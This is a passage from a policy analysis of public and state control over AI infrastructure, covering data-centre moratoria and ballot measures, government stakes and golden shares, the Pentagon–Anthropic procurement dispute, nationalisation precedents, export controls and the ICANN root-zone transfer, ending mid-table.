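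One of those critics, Gina Hinojosa, defeated Abbott on 3 November. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised to stop all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes new rules. According to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026), she wants the rules to make companies pay for the power infrastructure they need, hire union labour, protect local water and stop using secrecy agreements. She would also give residents a part in the decisions. The extent of her legal powers is uncertain, and the legislature sits until May.

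Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites an estimate of 25 gigawatts of projects under construction in Texas and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. A further 90 gigawatts are only announced or under study. If Hinojosa's moratorium exempts projects that already have permits, it would cover about three-quarters of this total, though much of that might never have been built anyway. If Texas adopts her rules, households there may pay less for electricity, but her published demands would not give Texans any say over what the companies train.

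### Votes, polls and abandoned projects

Local voters were even less welcoming to data centres. On 3 November, voters in towns and counties across ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters in Ohio alone approved 21 restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

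Most of these measures restricted data centres without banning them outright. Many set a limit of about 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but excludes a large AI campus, and some only paused approvals for 180 days. One Kansas measure was much harder to undo. It imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

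Citizens proposed more than half of the measures. A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, the companies' spending did not win back what they were losing, unlike the elite's spending in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Companies have done better in state capitals, where they have fewer people to persuade. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. In Illinois, a bill on data centres' water and energy use stalled again after the election, and negotiators hoped to have new wording by 18 December. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) describes a rival proposal that left out most of the difficult energy rules and would instead have developers make annual payments to the communities that host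 their data centres.

Opinion polls help explain the local results, but the answers depend on what people were asked.

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC/SSRS exit poll | Building a new data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed | CNA |
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | Importance of limiting construction of data centres that power AI | 42% said very important or the most important issue | CNA |
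| University of Houston, likely Texas voters | Limiting the number of data centres in the state | 79% in favour | CNA |
| Ohio Northern University, Ohio adults | Legal restrictions and power caps on the largest data centres | 57% in favour | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Quinnipiac, likely New York voters | The most important issue in choosing a governor | 2% said AI data centres | WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) |

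People can dislike a data centre next door without caring much about the issue in a statewide election. None of these questions was about who should control AI. Someone who opposes a local data centre because of noise or electricity bills may not mind if the same company builds it in the next county.

The value of blocked or delayed projects has grown quickly. Quinn Emanuel cites one count of $64 billion in the two years to March 2025 and another of $156 billion in 2025 alone. An Atlantic Council essay by Jeannie Salo, an energy consultant, puts the figure for the first three months of 2026 at more than $130 billion, across 75 projects.

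The companies haven't lost most of that money. The totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and only 25 were cancelled in 2025. A developer may also apply in several places while planning to build in one. When Abbott announced his pause, Texas had 474 gigawatts of grid connection requests in its queue, which he said was about five times the grid's peak demand. When a developer withdraws a request that a town opposed, it may never have planned to build there.

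### What hosts have obtained

Ireland and Singapore both got better terms by pausing new data centres for several years, but those terms concerned only energy. Irish regulators stopped new data-centre connections around Dublin in 2021 and lifted the restriction in December 2025. New sites must now have enough generation or battery storage of their own to match the power they take from the grid, and must get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources within six years. Singapore stopped allowing new data centres in 2019 and began to allow them again in 2022 under strict efficiency rules.

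A region could ask for computing power in return for hosting a data center. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that competition for the few sites with good power connections has given American regions more leverage than they had five years ago. They suggest asking for compute for local universities, research partnerships or a share in the project's profits. They admit that most officials still accept the first offer, partly because they fear losing the project to another region.

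An H100 chip and its cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 such chips. If the host reserved 2% of them for a university, the university would have about 1,400 chips to use as it liked. Unlike a tax payment, this would give somebody outside the company control over a small part of the infrastructure. The university would still need a guarantee that the company would keep those chips up to date.

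National governments can charge for permission too. The United States allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to A&O Shearman. The government gained money but no ownership of the technology, which stayed with the two companies.

### Who benefits when building stops

Limits on new data centres may protect the companies that already own data centres. The National Law Review points out that existing sites face less competition when new ones are harder to build, so their owners can charge higher rents. State law usually protects approved projects from later restrictions. Owners of existing sites can also install more efficient chips and do more work with the same electricity while newcomers wait for permits.

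Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of data centres, of which established companies own 8. Developers plan another 10 gigawatts, of which newcomers would own 6. If everything is built, the established companies' share falls from 80% to 60%. An objector who blocked all the new projects to weaken these companies would instead help them keep their 80% share.

However, investors did not see the Texas election as good news for the industry. In the days after the vote, SpaceX's shares fell by 12.5%, Oracle's by 9% and CoreWeave's by almost 19%. Other election news may have contributed, but the falls suggest that these companies' value depends heavily on data centres they have yet to build. A company with many finished data centres and few plans for more might have gained.

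Supporters of a pause can reply that a host has the most bargaining power before it grants a permit, and loses it by approving every project before deciding what to ask for. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting, so it matters what the host studies during the delay. New York is studying the effects of data centres on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. This should help it set a fair electricity price, but will not help much with deciding who may use the computing power or who can order a model to be stopped, because nobody has asked the regulators to study those questions.

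The host could also design the pause to give established companies less of an advantage. It might apply the same conditions when they expand an existing site, as New York's order does for large expansions, or reserve some of the next grid connections for newcomers. Reserving connections would be harder if a newcomer were backed by one of the big cloud companies.

### Local vetoes and foreign rivals

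Salo objects on different grounds, arguing that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of local opposition, even if its engineers stay ahead of China's. In one of her scenarios, set in 2030, an adversary's military can reorganise its supply lines within hours while American forces wait for computing power delayed by permit disputes. She also says that China, Russia and Iran are encouraging opposition to American data centres, though she accepts that residents' worries about water and electricity are legitimate.

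This is a serious argument for anyone who would rather have AI infrastructure controlled by an American company than by a hostile government. But a refusal in one place reduces the national total only if the company can't build elsewhere in the country. A one-year pause would lengthen the usual two-year wait for a large AI data centre to three years in the state that imposed it, but not in other states. If chips are scarcer than sites, as one analyst quoted by Zeitlin suggests, companies will install the same chips in another state.

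Companies that moved to the Gulf to avoid American permits would escape local pressure in the United States but face the greater danger of military attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

Salo's argument is stronger if many states act together. At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium by October. If most of them adopted one, companies would have fewer places to go, much as oil companies did in the 1970s, and the states could ask for far more than lower electricity bills. But the country would build less while the states negotiated.

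National minimum standards might avoid some of this conflict, because states could no longer undercut one another and construction could continue. The NYU Stern Center recommends that companies support enforceable federal rules, mainly on electricity prices, water and jobs. It also mentions auditing standards for AI, the only item on its list that would apply to the systems inside the data centers.

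## Transferring control to the state or the public

Permits and grid connections give public authorities power over data center buildings. A national government that wants influence over the models inside can buy part of the company, attach conditions to its purchases, or take the company over. The United States tried or threatened several of these in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main instruments, roughly from least to most government control.

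| Instrument | Legal basis in the United States | Compensation | What has to change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting equity | Agreement with the company | The price of the shares, unless the company donates them | Nothing the company needs to operate |
| Golden share | Agreement, usually in return for an official approval | None if the company agrees | A written list of vetoes |
| Conditions on procurement | Contract and procurement law | The contract price | A working copy of the model, or access to one |
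| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Payment for what the state orders | A place at the front of the queue |
| Publicly owned compute | Spending that Congress approves | Market prices for land, chips and power | Nothing from present holders |
| Full nationalisation | An act of Congress | Fair market value | Weights, decryption keys, supplier contracts, and staff who are willing to stay |

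Public compute is hard to place, because the state fully controls what it builds but takes nothing away from anyone else.

### Shares without a say

In August 2025 the US federal government bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it little independent voting power.

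Intel may not have agreed freely to the government's stake. Days before the deal, Trump called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump says he then suggested the stake and Tan agreed.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 40 companies in which the federal government held stakes by 19 November 2026, and 41 by early December. Most of the money went to Intel. Earlier administrations also bought stakes in companies, but usually during a war or financial crisis and with the approval of Congress. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the current portfolio had been built without a plan or legislation.

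The US government may next take stakes in AI developers. On 5 June 2026, Trump said of a possible public share in these companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, according to Mint, reports emerged that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into a government-run fund.

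When TIME later asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake. In all these remarks, Trump was discussing part-ownership, not outright nationalisation.

At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. The stake would not give the public any say in what OpenAI builds.

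### What a 5% stake and a golden share can stop

A golden share gives its holder, usually a state, a veto over specified decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The legal basis was the President's power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad and closing certain plants. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it dropped the plan after the administration objected.

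An AI developer with no foreign buyer doesn't need that approval, so a government would have to either offer something else, such as an export licence, or pass a law.

The state could hold 5% of a $1 trillion developer in non-voting shares. Alternatively, it could hold a golden share that lets it veto the sale of the company or its weights, and the closure of any data centre that serves public bodies.

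| The company decides to | 5% non-voting stake | Golden share |
|---|---|---|
| Sell itself to a foreign buyer | Cannot stop it, but collects 5% of the price | Can stop it |
| Close a data centre that serves hospitals | Cannot stop it | Can stop it |
| License its weights to a foreign firm for 20 years | Cannot stop it | Probably cannot, since a licence is not a sale |
| Publish its weights for anyone to download | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
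| Train a larger model without outside tests | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Turn down a government contract | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |

The golden share lets the state veto only the decisions on its list. Its drafters could add licences, publication and untested training runs, but they have to think of each in advance. The company must also give notice early enough for the state to act, since a veto over publication is useless if officials learn of a release after it happens. No list would help with the last row, because a veto can't compel anyone to act.

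If the developer is a public benefit corporation, the state could probably use its stake to sue over the company's public purpose, but the suit would be unlikely to succeed.

Owning a financial stake in the company may make the state less willing to regulate it. If the stake is worth $50 billion and a new safety rule would cut the company's value by 10%, the state would lose $5 billion by adopting the rule. A golden share doesn't create this conflict because it has no financial value.

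### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also try to influence AI companies as customers. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

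According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation is dated 3 March.

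Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different procurement laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court in California | Suspends the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Rules mostly for Anthropic |
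| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the designation under the second law, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and gone beyond what the first law allowed. She rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies.

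The Washington majority held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more restrictions to Claude, since it already trains some into the model. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

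As a result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but may not enforce the wider bans. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would. Seventeen former national security officials have warned the court that developers will stop writing safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

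The court record also helps show what a state would need to take over. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Its terms of use bind the Pentagon only by contract. So the Pentagon already had effective control of the copy it was using, apart from whatever Anthropic had trained into it. But Anthropic decides how to train the next model, and each new model completely replaces the old one. Because the most advanced models are surpassed every few weeks, a state that took only the weights would soon have an outdated model.

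Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The act would work well for compute, since an official could tell a cloud company to serve a military customer first. It is much less clear that the act allows the government to make a developer drop its terms of use or train a different model, and Hegseth never asked a court to decide.

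### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

In November 2026 the White House helped decide who would run Nvidia, although the government owned no stake in it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him unanimously on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

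Much of the White House's role is on record. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 20 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* reported that he then sent members of his administration to win over the board during the weekend. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying Vice President JD Vance was one of them. Nvidia acknowledged that input from "senior levels" of the government had satisfied the board that Huang posed no security risk, and Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them."

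The claim that Trump himself phoned into the board meeting has weaker support. Mollman notes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that it comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Semafor.

The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply, which Trump said made them easier to persuade. The shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. But the board also needed an assurance about its security concerns that only the government could provide. Trump said the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, while the board's investigation continued.

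The next day Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the company did not need the help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). By 1 December Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia. He holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, and the White House says outside institutions manage them independently.

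### Building a public alternative

Publicly owned AI computers are still small. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, England, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

Public compute can be useful without matching the leading company's. Matching OpenAI would take about 25 data centres of 100 megawatts at roughly $10 billion each, though newer chips would reduce the number. At the same rate, about $3 billion would buy 20,000 H100s, which could run an open-weight model for a country's hospitals and benefits offices if their usual supplier withdrew or raised its prices. Having that substitute could help a government stand up to an AI company, much as having other sources of oil helped the oil companies stand up to Iran in 1951.

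Public compute would still depend on Nvidia for chips and on somebody else to train good open-weight models. It also would not stop a company from misusing its own model.

### Taking over a whole company

An American President can't nationalise a company simply by ordering it. Harry Truman tried in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he needed authority from Congress. Until then, little changed inside the mills, because the government had appointed the companies' own presidents to run them.

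If Congress authorized it by statute, the government could take over an AI company, but it would have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means fair market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026. Buying both Anthropic and OpenAI, with OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking, would cost about $2.5 trillion, roughly half of the federal government's annual revenue. A buy-out price agreed in advance could lower the cost, but neither company has agreed to one. The government would also take on the companies' financial obligations, including Anthropic's long-term compute contracts.

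Owning the shares would give the government the right to appoint the board. To use and control the models, it would also need every copy of the weights and their decryption keys. It would need Amazon, Google and other suppliers to keep providing compute, and some of their contracts may let them leave if the company changes hands. Keeping the staff would be hardest, because no statute can force researchers to stay in their jobs. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got the board's firing of Sam Altman reversed by threatening to leave.

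### How atomic energy changed hands

The United States has completed one transfer of this kind, although it was from one part of the state to another. The army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and after the war Congress had to decide who should control the technology. One bill would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic energy agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and Congress chose civilian control instead. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians appointed by the President with the Senate's consent.

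At midnight on 31 December the commission took over the laboratories, factories, uranium and bombs, along with more than 40,000 people, most of whom worked for contractors. General Electric kept running the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California kept Los Alamos. The people who knew how to do the work therefore stayed under contract and now answered to the commission.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only lawful owner of fissionable material and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that produced it. The act cancelled private patents on atomic weapons and on producing fissionable material, and provided for compensating their owners. It also made most information about atomic energy secret as soon as anyone produced it.

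The military and private companies later regained some control over nuclear technology. In 1948 Truman refused to transfer the bombs from civilian to military custody, but in 1951 he began to hand some over, and by the early 1960s the military held most of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence and patent civilian nuclear inventions. The government still owned the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership, and it never let companies own weapons.

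AI would be a harder case than the atomic bomb. The government already owned the bomb factories in 1946, so it had no shareholders to buy out. It was also practically the only customer, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions. Uranium is difficult to produce, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

### Why the public might want control

One argument for public control concerns who should make certain decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Most people would agree that a company shouldn't have such a veto. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed too, saying that the department makes military decisions. He and Hegseth disagreed on a narrower question, whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for some purposes. A customer can accept such a refusal if it has other suppliers,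 but this would be much harder if only one company could supply the technology.

State ownership may also help where competition keeps companies from slowing down. A developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a state that owned all the leading domestic developers could delay all their models at once. Foreign rivals would limit how long it could wait.

The financial argument for government equity in AI companies is that taxpayers funded much of the early research and should share the profits. A tax would also give them a share, without making the government an investor in the companies it regulates.

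### A more dangerous holder

The main objection to state control is that the state could become a worse monopolist than the one it replaced. A company that dominated AI would still have to obey courts, pay taxes and submit to the police, whereas a government that owned the leading models would command the police itself, and its citizens could not switch to another provider. In its analysis of AI-enabled coups, Forethought includes heads of state among the people who might use such systems to seize power.

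DeHaven makes a milder version of this objection, comparing the government to a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

The Anthropic dispute lends some support to the objection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, publish its reasons and go to court when the government retaliated. If the government had owned Anthropic, it would have been overruling its own employees, and an official who objected could have lost their job.

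Defenders of public ownership can point out that private ownership did not keep politics out of Nvidia's boardroom. A golden share with a published list of vetoes might be more open than phone calls to directors. That would be an improvement if the formal powers replaced the informal ones, but a government could easily use both.

The danger depends a lot on the policy used. A public data centre makes control less concentrated by adding another holder of AI infrastructure. Nationalising every leading developer would combine several rivals into one, owned by the state, which also makes the laws.

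### Limits on the state's own power

A ring-fenced fund could hold the public's shares and limit ministers' control over them. Norway's oil fund works roughly this way. The central bank manages it under rules that parliament can examine, and the fund may own only a small part of any one company. An American fund for AI shares would need managers whom the President could not dismiss at will, but Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made such protection harder to write into law.

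Limits on the government's voting rights, like those it accepted at Intel, prevent it from outvoting other shareholders. They would have made no difference at Nvidia, where the government had no votes.

Congress could divide authority over the models, for example by letting the executive run them, requiring a court's permission to use them for surveillance, and giving a legislative committee control of the budget. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of approving an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.8%. If one party controls all three and they always agree, the chance is 20%. The protection from dividing authority therefore depends as much on rivalry between the institutions as on the law.

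A state that uses several suppliers avoids depending on any one company, but it can also choose the supplier most willing to comply. Using several suppliers protects the public from the state only if some of them are prepared to refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

A stated exit plan would at least prevent a temporary holding from becoming permanent by default. When the US government took over the railways in the First World War, Congress required it to return them within 21 months of peace, and the government did so in March 1920. The Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after the company's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. By contrast, the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie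 Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 without a fixed end date and still had not released them in August 2026. Klaassen sees no exit strategy for the stakes the government has bought since 2025.

Returning an AI company to private owners would be less complete than returning a railway, because the government could sell every share and still have a copy of the weights. An exit clause would also have to require officials to delete their copies and let someone outside the government verify the deletion.

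## When the objectors are other countries

Only the American government can nationalise an American AI developer or take a golden share in one. Other governments can regulate how people in their own territory use the developer's models, and the European Union, with its large market, can impose painful fines. But their citizens have no vote on what the American government permits, and a court in Paris or Nairobi can't make an American company defy its own government. Foreign governments can expect little help from American courts, because the main export control statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review.

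### Nineteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The article calls the use of export law to control access to a model unprecedented. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, but in July Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

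The department may have had a good reason. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards that could have helped people exploit unknown software flaws. But the department never published the letter, and foreign governments had no formal way to challenge it. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

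Since 19 November the department has also required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence, whatever the destination, if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so the rule closes much of the rental market that Chinese companies had used to get round the earlier controls.

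Because the rule exempts American companies, it makes it harder for the five countries to reduce their dependence on those companies than to increase it. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects the rule to have less effect on firms that rent from an American cloud company than on telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips. Singapore's government said it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the department decides whether to change it.

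### Where the data sit, who owns the chips, and who sets the rules

Few countries have much AI compute of their own. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers examined nine large public cloud providers in 2025 and found AI chips in their data centres in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. (Other summaries of the study put the total at 32 or 34 countries.) Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The study leaves out government supercomputers and smaller providers. It also records which chips a site offers but not how many, a limitation of the method that OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. A country could therefore be one of the 24 and still have far too few chips to train a leading model.

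American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud locations with AI chips, Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies ran six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. This is a rough estimate, since the operator is unidentified for more than a third of the investment.

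The operator's nationality matters because a state may claim authority over its companies abroad as well as its own territory. Suppose a hospital keeps its records in a local data centre that an American company runs. Local law can require the records to stay in the country, but American law can require the company to hand over data it stores anywhere. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee French data would never be handed over in this way.

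If the state buys the chips and runs them itself, no cloud company can suspend the hospital's service, although the state will eventually need new chips. If the model belongs to an American developer, the developer's terms of use and the US government's orders still apply to it. If the state runs an open-weight model instead, it can set most of the rules itself.

A state can also set rules without owning much AI infrastructure. The EU hosts little AI compute, but its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there. Bijan Burnard, who runs two technology companies, argues in The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* that most governments work on only one of these problems, usually the location of data, because it is the easiest to address through legislation.

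### How the internet's root zone changed hands

Foreign governments have seen the United States give up control of shared infrastructure before. One example is the internet's root zone, a small file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ke, and the computers that hold each domain's records. Whoever controls the file could in principle make a whole country's web addresses stop working.

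The United States had this power because it had paid for much of the early internet. In June 1998 it promised to hand the work to a new private non-profit by September 2000. ICANN, founded in California for this purpose, signed an agreement with the Commerce Department in November 1998, and a separate contract in 2000 covered the root zone's records. ICANN processed requests for changes, the department approved them, and an American company, now called Verisign, published the file. The department kept renewing its role after the promised date passed.

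Brazil, China, South Africa and others objected at a United Nations summit in December 2003 and wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its power to approve changes. Weeks later, after complaints from American conservatives, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain for pornography. That gave the objectors a good example of political interference, and the EU began to support a larger role for governments. But the next summit, in November 2005, produced only a discussion forum with no power to decide anything.

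Pressure grew again after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for ICANN's oversight to become more international. On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's participants could agree on a plan to replace it. The plan needed broad support and had to keep the system secure and stable, meet its users' needs and preserve an open internet. The department also ruled out any replacement led by governments, so the states that had objected longest could not take over.

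The plan took two years. Congress barred the department from spending money on the transfer until the end of September 2016, and Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to extend the ban. On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued, claiming that officials were giving away government property without Congress's consent and endangering free speech. A federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer on 30 September, and the contract expired that night.

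No government now approves changes to the root zone. An affiliate of ICANN keeps the records, and representatives of domain registries, internet users, governments and other groups can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's .ru domain, a change over which an American official would have had a formal say six years earlier. ICANN refused two days later.

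Much of the system is still under American law. ICANN remains a Californian non-profit and must obey American courts and sanctions. Verisign still publishes the root zone file. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm, and ICANN blocked it two weeks later. Foreign governments mostly advise ICANN through a committee.

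The United States gave way partly because it had little to lose. Approving changes was routine work that earned no money, and ICANN already did most of the rest. The executive could end the arrangement by letting a contract lapse, without a new law. American control also depended on the operators of the servers that distribute the file, some of them in Europe and Japan, who could have switched to another version. A split would have hurt everyone, so the United States had reason to keep its partners satisfied, as it did at Intelsat.

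Chips and models are a much harder case. They bring American companies hundreds of billions of dollars and give the American armed forces an advantage. Other countries also can't replace Nvidia as easily as a server operator could load another file. The precedent fits shared administrative work better, such as keeping a register of AI incidents or certifying the laboratories that test models.

### Claiming an orbit

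Some governments have tried to claim a resource that others were already using. Geostationary satellites orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, and only a limited number can operate there without interfering with one another's signals. In December 1976, equatorial states including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit was a natural resource produced by the Earth's gravity, and that anyone stationing a satellite there needed their permission.

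The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over outer space. The Bogotá states replied that nobody had legally defined where space begins. No major space power accepted this argument, and the Bogotá states could not remove a satellite or prevent a launch.

Their complaint was more reasonable than their legal claim. Rich countries were filling the orbit first-come, first-served, and the best positions might be gone before poorer countries could afford a satellite. These countries did better at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, where each member has one vote. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a plan that reserved for every member at least one orbital position and enough radio spectrum to serve its own territory. A country keeps its position even if it has no satellite. But the plan covered only certain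 frequencies, and a country that wanted to use its position still needed money and usually had to rely on someone else to launch its satellite.

A treaty could reserve compute for latecomers in the same way, but unused chips lose value while an empty orbital position keeps it. If the treaty set aside a fixed amount equal to 1% of today's AI compute, and the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the reserve would be about 0.03% of the total after three years. Latecomers would do better with a percentage of each year's new capacity. The satellite plan was also partly self-enforcing, because operators who ignored each other's positions risked interference with their own signals. AI companies face no similar risk when they ignore countries that have no compute.

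### What dependent countries can do now

| Option | Cost | Remaining dependence | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
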